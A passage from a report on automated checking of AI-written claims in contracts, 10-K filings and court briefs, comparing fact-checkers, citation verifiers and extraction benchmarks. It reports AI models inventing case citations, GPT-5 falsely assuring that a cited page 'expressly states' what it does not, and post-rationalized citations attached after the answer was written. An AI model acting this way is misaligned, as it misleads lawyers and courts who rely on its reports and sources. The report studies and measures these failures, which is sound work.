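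An LLM judge receives similar material in a prompt and writes a verdict. It can also explain the verdict, but it costs more and may not provide a usable probability. For example, OpenAI's interface for GPT-6 Astra doesn't return the probabilities of the words the model generates. A user can ask for a confidence level, but the model generates that as text too.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 human-labeled claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, too close to tell apart with a sample of this size. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra cost $8.93.

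The two models made different mistakes, though. Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2%), while Astra passed 28 (14.1%). But Jev raised fewer false alarms on the 297 supported claims, about 54 compared with about 79 for Astra, going by the published rates. Since Jev returns a probability, a user could reduce its false accepts by requiring a higher probability before passing a claim. To tell which model is better at the task, one would have to compare their false accepts at the same rate of false alarms.

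Do Rosario and Atef also tried checking every claim with Jev and sending to Astra only those where Jev's confidence was low. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims and had a balanced accuracy of 74.1%, but it still passed 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so Jev's confidence was not much use for finding its mistakes.

Agreement between two models may be a better sign that a verdict is right. GauntletScore, the commercial checker that Hobbs and Hinson built and sell, combines two decision models with a general language model. If both decision models are highly confident that the source supports a claim, the system usually passes it without using the language model. In their full test, the system passed 5,911 claims this way, and 98.7% of them were supported, compared with 78% of all claims in the test. One highly confident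 model might do nearly as well, so it is unclear how much the agreement adds.

### Scores on the main benchmark

That test was LLM-AggreFact, the standard benchmark for checkers. Tang and colleagues assembled it from ten existing datasets. It now has eleven, and its test set contains 29,320 claims. Most of the claims are sentences that language models wrote when summarising news, interviews and meetings or answering questions. None of the datasets consists of contracts or company filings.

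The headline score is the average of the balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371. The averaging method affects the score. When Do Rosario and Atef pooled their 495 claims instead, Jev's balanced accuracy rose from 73.3% to 79.3%, although no verdicts changed.

As of 15 November 2026, the five highest published averages all belonged to decision models and ranged from 78.5% to 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.5% for GauntletScore, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the order of the top systems means little. They have released the system's verdict on every claim, so others can check the score, but they have not released the system. Results differ far more between datasets than between systems. The leading systems all score about 90% on a dataset called REVEAL and about 60% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from experts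 in various fields.

The averages combine these rates:

| | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| One of its decision models alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |

A checker as accurate as the best on this benchmark passes more than a fifth of unsupported claims and rejects almost a fifth of supported ones. The decision model alone would reject fewer supported claims but pass a third of unsupported ones.

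Hobbs and Hinson also break the scores down by the length of the source:

| Words in the source | Claims | GauntletScore | One decision model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 8,524 | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| 200 to 399 | 11,185 | 80.2% | 78.5% |
| 400 to 799 | 6,056 | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| 800 and over | 3,555 | 77.4% | 74.7% |

Scores fall unevenly as sources get longer, and each length band contains a different mix of datasets, so length may not be the only cause. The second column matters more for contracts and filings. For 88% of the claims, the source has fewer than 800 words. Even the short agreements in ContractNLI average roughly twice that, and a 10-K can run to tens of thousands of words. A score of 79.5% is therefore best read as an estimate of how well a checker judges a claim once a search has found the right page or two, and it is weak evidence of how well the checker would do if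 given a whole annual report.

The 558 news summaries discussed earlier are the benchmark's closest match to a memo about a long document. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the decision model caught 21. Only GauntletScore judged 15 of the summaries correctly, and eight of those judgments depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time to isolate a wrong detail. The wrong details included swapped sides, incorrect times or quantities, and a writer whom the article never names. AI agents did this error analysis, and no person checked it. Tang and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from splitting claims, but most of the claims they tested were single sentences. Splitting probably helps more when the claim is a whole paragraph.

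Because GauntletScore is strict, it rejects some supported claims. This was clearest on a set of Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources, where it kept only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the decision model alone. Many of its mistakes were rejections of fair paraphrases or of claims that included a trivial detail missing from the source.

One of the system's rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. The test has many more supported claims, so the rule rejected about half a percent of each group, making it roughly as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one. Hobbs and Hinson don't explain the false alarms, but a simple comparison could easily reject "about $5 million" when the source has "$4,980,000", or a total that the writer correctly added up.

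### Statutes and contracts

The legal tests are smaller, and most use older or weaker models. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, generated answers to questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. Software extracted 968 claims from the answers. A legal expert reviewed them all, accepted 838 as valid and labelled how each related to the legal text. Das and colleagues then ran RefChecker on the valid claims, prompting a language model for a three-way verdict on each.

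| Expert's label | Law | Claims | Share the checker labelled correctly | Share of the checker's verdicts of this kind that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | GDPR | 295 | 73.4% | 84.6% |
| Supported | Civil code | 284 | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| Not mentioned | GDPR | 151 | 72.2% | 68.1% |
| Not mentioned | Civil code | 77 | 62.3% | 53.3% |
| Contradicted | GDPR | 7 | 14.3% | 2.6% |
| Contradicted | Civil code | 24 | 33.3% | 24.2% |

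RefChecker did poorly on contradictions. The percentages imply that it found 9 of the 31 and wrongly reported a contradiction about 62 times. The exact rates are very uncertain because there were so few contradictions, but a lawyer would soon stop reading reports that were mostly wrong.

A checker that only passes or rejects claims doesn't need to distinguish "contradicted" from "not mentioned". RefChecker's results look better when the two are merged. It passed about 26% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 22% of the supported ones, which is close to the results on LLM-AggreFact even though RefChecker used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The distinction still matters to whoever fixes the text, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim the source doesn't mention may only need a different source.

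For contracts, the main test is still ContractNLI, in which Koreeda and Manning paired non-disclosure agreements with 17 standard statements. Its test set has 123 agreements and 2,091 verdicts, 903 of which should be "not mentioned". A program that always answered "supported" would get 46% right. ContractNLI scores are plain accuracy over three labels, so they aren't comparable with balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact.

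In October 2026, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne tested ten open models in *Breaking Bureaucracy*. The models can run on inexpensive hardware, which helps anyone who cannot send confidential contracts to an outside company. None had been trained on the task. The best, Google's Gemma-4 26B, got 81.2% right, and the smallest Mistral model got 57.5%. The BERT-based system from 2021, which Baratov and colleagues retrained for comparison, got 86.9%. However, it had the advantage of training on contracts paired with the same 17 statements used in the test, so a lawyer could not count on that accuracy when checking a different statement.

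Contradictions were hard to find here too, with F1 scores of 0.44 for Gemma and 0.36 for the BERT system. Baratov and colleagues also tested whether each model gave its chosen label a higher probability when the label was right than when it was wrong. For most models the probability was not a reliable guide, and for Gemma-4 26B it failed every test. As with Jev, a user could not safely review only the low-probability verdicts.

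A larger model doesn't necessarily do better. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, September 2026), which uses ContractNLI as one of its starting points, tested three Qwen 3.5 models on 200 of the pairs with reasoning turned off. They scored from 70.5% to 72.9%, and the largest, with 397 billion parameters, scored 71.4%. In Baratov and colleagues' study, a Qwen 3.5 model with 27 billion parameters scored 79.3% with reasoning, and one with 9 billion scored 75.9% without it.

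The prompts may explain part of the gap. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to be conservative and not to infer unstated legal terms, so the models may have answered "not mentioned" too often. The sample of 200 also leaves a margin of error of about six points either way. Neither study tested the strongest commercial models as checkers, so these figures are probably well below what a firm could get today with one of those models, if confidentiality allowed it.

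### Questions about 10-Ks

Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG*, compared six kinds of checker on annual reports. Their test, FinBench-QA-Hallucination, has 755 questions, each asking about a page from a 10-K and paired with an AI-written answer. Human reviewers judged that the page supported 513 of the answers but not the other 242.

Kumar and colleagues ran each checker twice, first with only the text of the page and then with a list of facts that software had extracted from it. One such fact was that Procter & Gamble gave guidance of 4% for the 2024 financial year. Nobody had corrected the lists, so some of the facts were wrong.

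F1 here measures how well a checker identifies grounded answers, not errors. Because 68% of the answers are grounded, a program that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.81. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the human labels, is harder to inflate. A perfect checker gets 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels gets 0.

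| Kind of checker | F1, text only | MCC, text only | MCC with extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Qwen3-235B) | 0.863 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| LLM fine-tuned as a judge (Lynx-8B) | 0.831 | 0.374 | 0.185 |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.809 | 0.177 | 0.117 |
| Trained classifier (Vectara) | 0.848 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Detector of unsupported phrases (LettuceDetect) | 0.827 | 0.343 | 0.054 |
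| Embedding similarity (Qwen-0.6B) | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |

The entailment model did no better than a program that accepted everything, even though the checkers' F1 scores look respectable and are close together. Their MCC scores differ more clearly. The LLM judge had the highest, but even its verdicts were only moderately correlated with the labels.

Adding the extracted facts made every checker worse. It changed the LLM judge's verdict on 113 answers, 20 for the better and 93 for the worse. The most common fault in the facts was a wrong period, followed by invented entities and wrong values. Kumar and colleagues found that LLM judges tended to rely on a neatly structured fact even when the prose contradicted it. Embedding similarity, which finds the line on the page most similar to the answer, lost only 9% of its MCC and then scored higher than the judge. In a larger system, a mistake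 in extracting a figure could also lead the judge to a wrong verdict even when the page states the figure correctly. Checking the extracted facts against the text first would reduce that risk.

The absolute scores warrant some caution. Kumar and colleagues chose each checker's threshold on the same 755 answers they used to score it, which inflates all of their scores. Qwen3-235B wrote the questions and answers that it later judged. The reviewers also counted an answer as ungrounded if it left out a unit, such as "million", that the page stated, so a checker could disagree with a label without misreading the page.

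### Equal scores and different mistakes

Two checkers with the same score can be wrong about different claims. Godbole and Jia compared Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, which had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2% on LLM-AggreFact. On ExpertQA, both scored about 60%, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke's rates were nearly the reverse. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two checkers both rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected.

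These differences also distort comparisons between the models that write the text. On a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of the writing models' room for improvement was 12.3 percentage points too low, and MiniCheck's was 11.2 points too high. Tuning the threshold can correct for this if some human labels are available, but only if it is tuned to match the true error rate. When Godbole and Jia tuned it for the highest balanced accuracy instead, their estimates of the error rate got worse.

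All five checkers in the study relied heavily on shared wording. Among summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most closely from the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different words. This is a serious weakness for checking contracts, because a false claim often copies the clause but leaves out "except" or changes one number, while a good summary for a client puts the clause into plain English. A checker with this bias would be most likely to accept the false claim and most likely to reject the good summary. The five checkers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on wording, but GauntletScore's rejections of fair paraphrases suggest that the problem remains.

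Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Godbole and Jia assume in their analysis that the labels are accurate, but acknowledge that they may not be. In four of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues used, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.80, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The other two had only one annotator per summary. A single expert labelled all the claims in Das and colleagues' legal test. In Kumar and colleagues' test, each answer was labelled by one reviewer, who was an AI researcher or engineer with some experience of finance.

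Even a few wrong labels can lower balanced accuracy a lot when unsupported claims are rare. Take 1,000 claims, of which 900 are really supported and 100 are not, and suppose that annotators mislabel 5% of each group. They will label 45 supported claims as unsupported and 5 unsupported claims as supported. A perfect checker would then appear to catch only 95 of 140 unsupported claims and to keep 855 of 860 supported ones:

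$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{855}{860}+\frac{95}{140}\right)\approx 83.6\%$$

Nobody knows how many of the labels in LLM-AggreFact are wrong, so it is hard to tell how far a score of 79.5% is from the best possible. Godbole and Jia suggest having people recheck the claims where a strong checker disagrees with the human label. That would be much less work than relabelling everything, but correcting only those labels would bias the scores in favour of the checker used to pick them, because any mistakes it shared with the annotators would stay in the data.

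## Checking that a citation exists, is quoted correctly and supports the statement

The checkers in the previous section are given the source text, but a court brief only names its sources. A citation in a brief can fail because the case does not exist, does not contain the quoted words, does not support the statement, or has since been overruled. *Misgrounding* means citing a real source that does not support the statement.

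Suppose the Supplier from the earlier examples stops delivering on purpose, and the Buyer sues for $9 million. The Supplier's lawyer argues that the $5 million cap still applies, and writes:

> A liability cap binds commercial parties "even where the breach was … deliberate". *Harlow Freight v. Denton Mills*, 412 Ex. Rep. 88, 93 (2014).

The case is invented. The citation points to volume 412 of an imaginary series, the Example Reports, where the opinion begins on page 88. The last number, which lawyers call a *pinpoint* or *pincite*, sends the reader to page 93. That page contains this passage:

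> Such a cap binds commercial parties even where the breach was careless. We need not decide whether it would do so if the breach was deliberate.

### Finding the case

Checking that a case exists is nearly mechanical. A program recognises the pattern of volume, series and page, looks it up in a database and compares the case name. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the free checker that the non-profit Free Law Project offers through CourtListener, its archive of US court opinions. A web page looks up one citation at a time. For a whole brief, developers can use an interface that compares every citation with more than 18 million in the archive and flags those it cannot find. *Harlow* would pass because a case with that name appears at the cited volume and page.

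The name matters because a made-up citation can land on a real page. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of an AI-written citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a case at that address, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A failed lookup is harder to interpret, because a genuine citation may be missing from the database. The June 2026 version of *Who Checks the Citations?* reports on 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no entry for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of these used the numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, the two big subscription services. At that rate, a checker that treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would raise about ten false alarms in a brief with 100 genuine citations. It should abstain or look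 elsewhere instead. Of 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash called 65.9% fabricated and GPT-5 called 25.0% fabricated. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the others by searching more widely.

Language models still invent cases, and newer models don't always do it less. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checked more than 8,000 citations in the resulting drafts. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The later models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

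### Matching the quotation

To test a quotation, a program searches the opinion for the quoted words. It first has to allow for the ways in which lawyers legitimately change them:

1. It standardises quotation marks, spacing and words that were hyphenated at the end of a line.
2. It cuts the quotation into fragments wherever there is an ellipsis.
3. It treats anything in square brackets as a permitted change. In "[T]he parties' dispute", for example, the brackets show that the writer has capitalised a letter.
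4. It checks that the fragments appear on the cited page in the right order.

A plain search without these steps would reject many legitimate quotations. Some differences are debatable even for people. When Liu and colleagues reviewed the errors their AI agent had reported in genuine briefs, they put doubtful ones, such as "fact checking" versus "factchecking", in a separate category.

The *Harlow* quotation passes all four steps, since "even where the breach was" appears on page 93 and "deliberate" appears later. But the ellipsis removes the end of one sentence and most of the next, including the court's refusal to decide the point. A program could reject any ellipsis that spans a full stop, but lawyers often omit whole sentences for good reason. String matching can establish that the quoted words are in the source, but not that the quotation is fair.

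Comparing a quotation with its source word for word catches errors that an entailment checker would miss. One of the misquotations that Liu and colleagues planted in real briefs changed the court's words "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The meaning is the same, so a checker that compares meanings would accept the misquotation.

It is a mistake to use a language model instead of an ordinary text search to check whether a quotation appears in its source. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, found that among wrong citations that came with a quotation and that GPT-5 had accepted, 92% quoted words that were nowhere on the cited page, even though the model had been given that page. A text search would have caught these with very little computation, and it can also confirm the wording behind a figure taken from a filing.

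### Reading for support

Checking whether a case supports a statement means judging entailment, which is not mechanical like the earlier steps. The right verdict for *Harlow* is "not mentioned" because the court left the question open, even though page 93 has nearly every word the brief needs (caps, commercial parties, deliberate breach).

Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, tested whether models can tell a page on the right subject from a page that supports the statement. He started with about 2,000 citations in court opinions and 750 in briefs, and kept those that offer a case as direct authority for a rule. About 30% of citations serve another purpose, such as recording a case's history or pointing to a contrary decision, and testing them for support would raise pointless alarms. He then corrupted some of the citations by substituting an unrelated case or by changing only the page number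 within the right case. Each model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page or case, and had to decide whether the citation was on point.

Four of the fourteen configurations show the range:

| Model | Unrelated case caught, opinions | Wrong page caught, opinions | Valid citations rejected, opinions | Wrong page caught, briefs | Valid citations rejected, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
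| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

Every configuration caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases. When Verma substituted another case cited in the same opinion, which was likely to be on a related subject, they caught between 74% and 93%. When he changed only the page, no model caught more than 61% of the wrong pages in opinions. Verma suggests that briefs were easier because they make narrower statements, so a wrong page stands out more, but he didn't test this.

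The explanations that came with the verdicts are more worrying than the missed errors. One altered citation attributed a remark about reading statements "in context" to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted it and supplied a sentence supposedly from that page. About two-thirds of the errors it missed came with a similar false assurance that the page "expressly states" something. A lawyer who skimmed the explanation would be more confident in the citation than if there had been no check. One remedy is to make the model copy out the sentence it relies on, then have ordinary code search the page for it.

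A wrong page number is a less serious error than a wrong case. It is often a clerical error, and the case as a whole may still support the statement. Three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the substituted pages may support the statement too, and the catch rates are probably a little too low. Verma's early experiments suggest that closely connected cases, such as a later decision that criticises the right one, may be even harder to catch.

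Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told models to check any quotation and not to accept a page merely for being on the right subject. He concludes that it made them more sceptical but not more selective, though his results on court opinions look more favourable than that. For 13 of the 14 configurations, the increase in wrong pages caught was larger than the increase in false alarms, meaning valid citations rejected. Claude Opus 4.6 went from catching 36.5% of wrong pages to 51.5%, while its false alarms rose from 4.1% to 5.1%. Part of the gain may come from a stricter threshold rather than better reading, but a firm would still want the stricter prompt for that model. It probably would not want it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled.

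### Later treatment

Suppose the Supplier's lawyer corrects the brief so that it cites *Harlow* only for careless breaches. The quotation is now exact and the page supports the statement. Suppose also that in 2021 a higher court held that a cap does not protect a party whose carelessness was extreme. *Harlow* then remains good law only for ordinary carelessness, and no one could learn that from reading the 2014 opinion alone.

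A program can list the later decisions that cite a case with another database lookup. It then has to work out what each decision did to the case, such as follow, distinguish, limit or overrule it, and on which point. Lawyers have long relied on commercial *citators* for this, chiefly Shepard's from LexisNexis and KeyCite from Thomson Reuters. CourtListener doesn't have this information yet. Hicks writes that the Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to label. In September 2026 the legal software company Filevine launched an AI citator and a tool for checking briefs. Its chief executive says the citator performs at least as well as Shepard's and KeyCite (Ambrogi, 2026, *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*), but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

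Models that write briefs need such a tool. Hicks describes recent tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

Checking whether a case is "good law" involves more than checking whether it has been overruled. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that an authority must also apply in the relevant jurisdiction and have the legal status the writer gives it. A passage from a dissent can come from a real case, be quoted exactly and fully support the statement, but it isn't the law. A real decision can also pass all three checks but come from a court whose decisions don't bind the one hearing the case.

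*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tests whether models can detect when the law has changed. It contains 6,294 plain-language claims about US Supreme Court rulings, each labelled supported, refuted or overruled. The claims come without citations, so the model has to find the authority as well as give a verdict. A language model wrote the claims from expert summaries of 3,299 cases. To find overrulings, the researchers compared claims from different cases, used a second model to pick out contradictory pairs, and checked the dates and outcomes of the two cases. They abandoned an ordinary entailment model because it was so bad at spotting overrulings. Even with the final method, human reviewers accepted only 74% of the overruled claims, compared with about 90% of the others.

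GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 60.0% of the 500 test claims from memory and on 57.4% with web search. Both scores are only slightly above the 56% that a program would get by always answering "supported", since 280 of the claims are supported. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do much better.

With search, the model got 13 fewer verdicts right out of 500, a difference that could easily be chance. Putta and colleagues blame searches that returned loosely related cases or cases outside the 3,299 that count as valid evidence. That helps explain why the model's score for finding the right cases fell from 0.232 to 0.212, since a case outside the list earns no credit even if it is relevant. It doesn't explain the drop in correct verdicts, which the team scored without regard to the cases cited. Putta and colleagues recommend restricting the search to a database of court decisions,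 which is a sensible precaution.

### Programs that run several tests

Liu and colleagues measured how well AI agents extract citations, find the cases and check them without help. Their collection has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them wrong in one of five ways: the case doesn't exist, the name belongs to a different case, the page is wrong, the quotation is altered, or the content is misstated. It doesn't test whether a case is still good law.

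In the June results, a GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its reports were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its reports were correct. At least half of the texts contained an error, far more than one would expect in ordinary briefs, so in practice a larger share of the reports would be false alarms. However, some of the reports counted as false alarms had found real mistakes. The GPT-5 agent found more than ten typing errors in briefs written before chatbots, including "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*.

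Results by type of error mostly follow the order of the tests. All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and wrong names. In the May version of the study, GPT-5 caught 82.6% of the altered quotations but only 18.2% of the wrong pages. It missed so many wrong pages largely because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. Verma's models were given the right text and still missed many wrong pages, so better access to the reports would solve only part of the problem.

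GPT-5 scored 84.0% for misstated content, much better than any result in Verma's test of wrong pages, but Verma's test is probably the better guide to how models handle a plausible statement that cites a real case. Most of the misstatements GPT-5 was tested on seem to come from 300 AI-written summaries of what a case decided, 258 of which were wrong. An agent that rejected every such summary would catch all 258 errors.

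Agents also run out of steps. More than a third of the errors that GPT-5 missed in three of the categories were ones it had not finished checking when it reached its 30-step limit. The typical text had only two citations, while the longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000.

Some tools rely more on ordinary code. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, an open-source program by two master's students. It extracts the case citations from a filing, then checks that each one is real and supports the text. It runs on Mellea, an IBM framework that lets programmers write rules for a model's output as code and reruns the model until the output follows them. This guarantees that an answer has the right form, but the answer can still be wrong. The students tested the program on 26 public filings, which took about eight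 minutes each, but the announcement gives no accuracy figure. All the filings contained false citations, so even a good result would be little evidence of how well the program works on a typical brief, where nearly all citations are genuine.

### Checking citations while writing

Legal research tools that search a database before they answer can cite what they find, but they still make mistakes. In 2025, the first preregistered test of such tools, for which the researchers fixed their method in advance, found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse. These percentages describe the products of that time and are not current error rates. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite the study as evidence that searching reduces, but does not eliminate, incorrect answers and misgrounded ones, which cite sources that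 do not support them.

A newer approach is to check each claim as part of writing the answer. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model call, the Drafter, answers a legal question from eight retrieved passages and attaches a passage's label to each claim. Ordinary code checks the structure of the answer. A second call to the same model, the Critic, then judges each claim against the passage cited for it. The Critic sees the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning, so that the reasoning can't affect its judgment.

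On 185 questions, GANDR scored 70.8%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. To count as correct, an answer had to reach the right conclusion and cite only passages that the search had returned. The second condition is similar to checking that a citation exists, but the score does not measure whether the cited passages support the claims.

Qian and colleagues say the claim-by-claim audit did not produce the 11.3-point gain. GANDR accepted the first draft in 98.6% of runs because the structure was in order, and rewriting never caused an answer to pass. When they made acceptance depend on the audit, the system rewrote almost everything and its score fell to 48.1%. The gain comes from the way the Drafter works and from leaving sound first drafts alone. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the gain shrank to 3.2 points.

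The audit records each claim, its citation and a verdict, and a lawyer can use this record to decide what to read first. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 of these claims and agreed on 131. On those 131, the audit's flags had a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.84.

The published rates imply that the audit flagged 96 of the 131 claims and was right about 77, while the annotators found fault with 88 in all. A program that flagged every claim would have had an F1 score of 0.80, so the audit's result is less reassuring than it sounds. The rates also imply that 11 of the 35 claims the audit passed lacked full support. The sample is small, but a reader who did not check the claims marked "supported" would be taking a real risk.

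GANDR also works only with the legal sources it is given. Its passages came from the test's own materials, so the right one was usually among them. Qian and colleagues present it as a way to keep citations correct, not as a tool for open legal research.

### Citations added afterwards

A citation can pass all four tests even if the model didn't use the cited source to write the claim. Suppose a model learned in training that caps on liability usually cover careless breaches. It writes that sentence from memory, then searches the retrieved cases for one that fits and cites *Harlow*. Qian and colleagues call such citations "post-rationalized", and list several earlier studies of correct answers with unreliable or post-rationalized citations.

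The tests in this section compare the finished sentence with the source, so they cannot detect when a model cites a clause that supports its answer but did not take the answer from that clause. One way to find out is to change the source and ask again. For example, clause 8.2 of a contract might cap liability at $5 million, and someone could change the cap to $7 million in the copy given to the model. If the model still answers $5 million and cites clause 8.2, the answer did not come from the clause. A single trial proves little because models vary from one run to the next, but repeated trials would show how far the answers depend on the cited text.

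If a case supports the statement, it makes no difference to a judge reading the brief how the lawyer or the model found it. The method matters more to someone who treats citations as a sign that the system has read the documents. A model that writes a sentence first and looks for support later will tend to choose a source that resembles the sentence, and the models in Verma's test had difficulty detecting when a source resembled a statement but didn't support it.

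### Counting the cases that reach a court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the public database of court cases that Hobbs and Hinson cite. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The database covers decisions in which a court dealt with false material produced by AI, including both invented cases and misgrounding. For one British immigration case from November 2025, for example, Charlotin records one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. The database leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that nobody noticed. Opposing lawyers can't be relied on to notice them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which Verma discusses, the other side apparently learned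 of the fabricated citations only when the California Court of Appeal raised them. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

The total doesn't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, and he largely credits better models and tools. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than two months, and some decisions probably take a while to reach him. The decline may also be better evidence about invented cases than about misgrounding, because a judge's clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the brief.

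## Extracting figures and contract terms into fixed fields

Many claims about contracts and accounts depend on one amount, one date or the presence of one clause. To check them, a program can first turn the document into a set of fields and then compare each claim with the matching one. This is how it might record a figure from the Supplier's annual report and a term from the supply contract:

| Field | Annual report | Supply contract |
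|---|---|---|
| Item or clause type | Total revenue | Cap on liability |
| Value or text | 424 | Present: full text of clause 8.2 |
| Unit | $ million | $ |
| Period | 2025 | Each Contract Year |
| Page | 41 | 90 |
| Quoted line | Total 400 424 | "shall not exceed $5,000,000 in any Contract Year, except…" |

The program puts the claim into the same fields. "The Supplier had revenue of $424,000 in 2025" becomes total revenue, 424, $ thousand, 2025. It then finds the record for that item and period, converts both amounts to dollars, and rejects the claim because the recorded figure is a thousand times larger.

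How closely two values must match depends on the field. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from PDFs, attaches a scoring rule to each field. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts can differ by 0.1% by default, and free text must have the same meaning, as judged by a language model. A checker would also need to allow for rounding in the claim.

The comparison is simple arithmetic and rarely goes wrong. Filling in the fields is harder, and a mistake in a field affects every claim checked against it. If a model recorded revenue as $424,000, the checker would accept the false claim above and reject every correct claim about revenue. For many figures in US filings, the program can avoid this risk by reading the company's own XBRL tags. Contracts rarely have such tags, so a model has to extract their terms from the text.

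### Valid form and correct content

A *schema* specifies the name of each field, whether it holds text or a number, and sometimes which values it may take. Ordinary code can check that a model's output follows the schema, and some systems prevent the model from writing anything that doesn't. Output that follows the schema can still contain wrong values.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 21 models followed a schema with how often they filled in the right values, mostly using passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5.4's output followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the answer key. The strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the key had "American", but other mismatches were real errors. For example, one output listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source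 text supported only "country music artist". A schema check can't detect that error because both values are valid text.

A strict schema may cause errors. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites measurements in which strict constraints produced more valid output but also more wrong answers in valid form. One possible cause is that the model cannot leave a required field blank. If the schema requires an amount for the Buyer's liability cap and the contract has no cap, the model has to invent an amount. The schema should therefore allow "not found" as a value.

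Models can also fail when a schema has too many fields. Ferguson and colleagues asked six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to fill in a 369-field schema from 10-K and 10-Q filings. None produced a valid output. Except for the Claude models, which couldn't take PDFs of more than 100 pages, they did much better on credit agreements of 100 to 250 pages, for which the schema had only 13 fields. The length of the output mattered more than the length of the document, so it makes sense to ask for a few fields at a time.

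### What a matching quotation establishes

Many systems also require a verbatim quotation to tie each value to the document. Ordinary code can look up that quotation in the source, just as it can for a quotation in a brief. How much a match guarantees depends on the matching rule.

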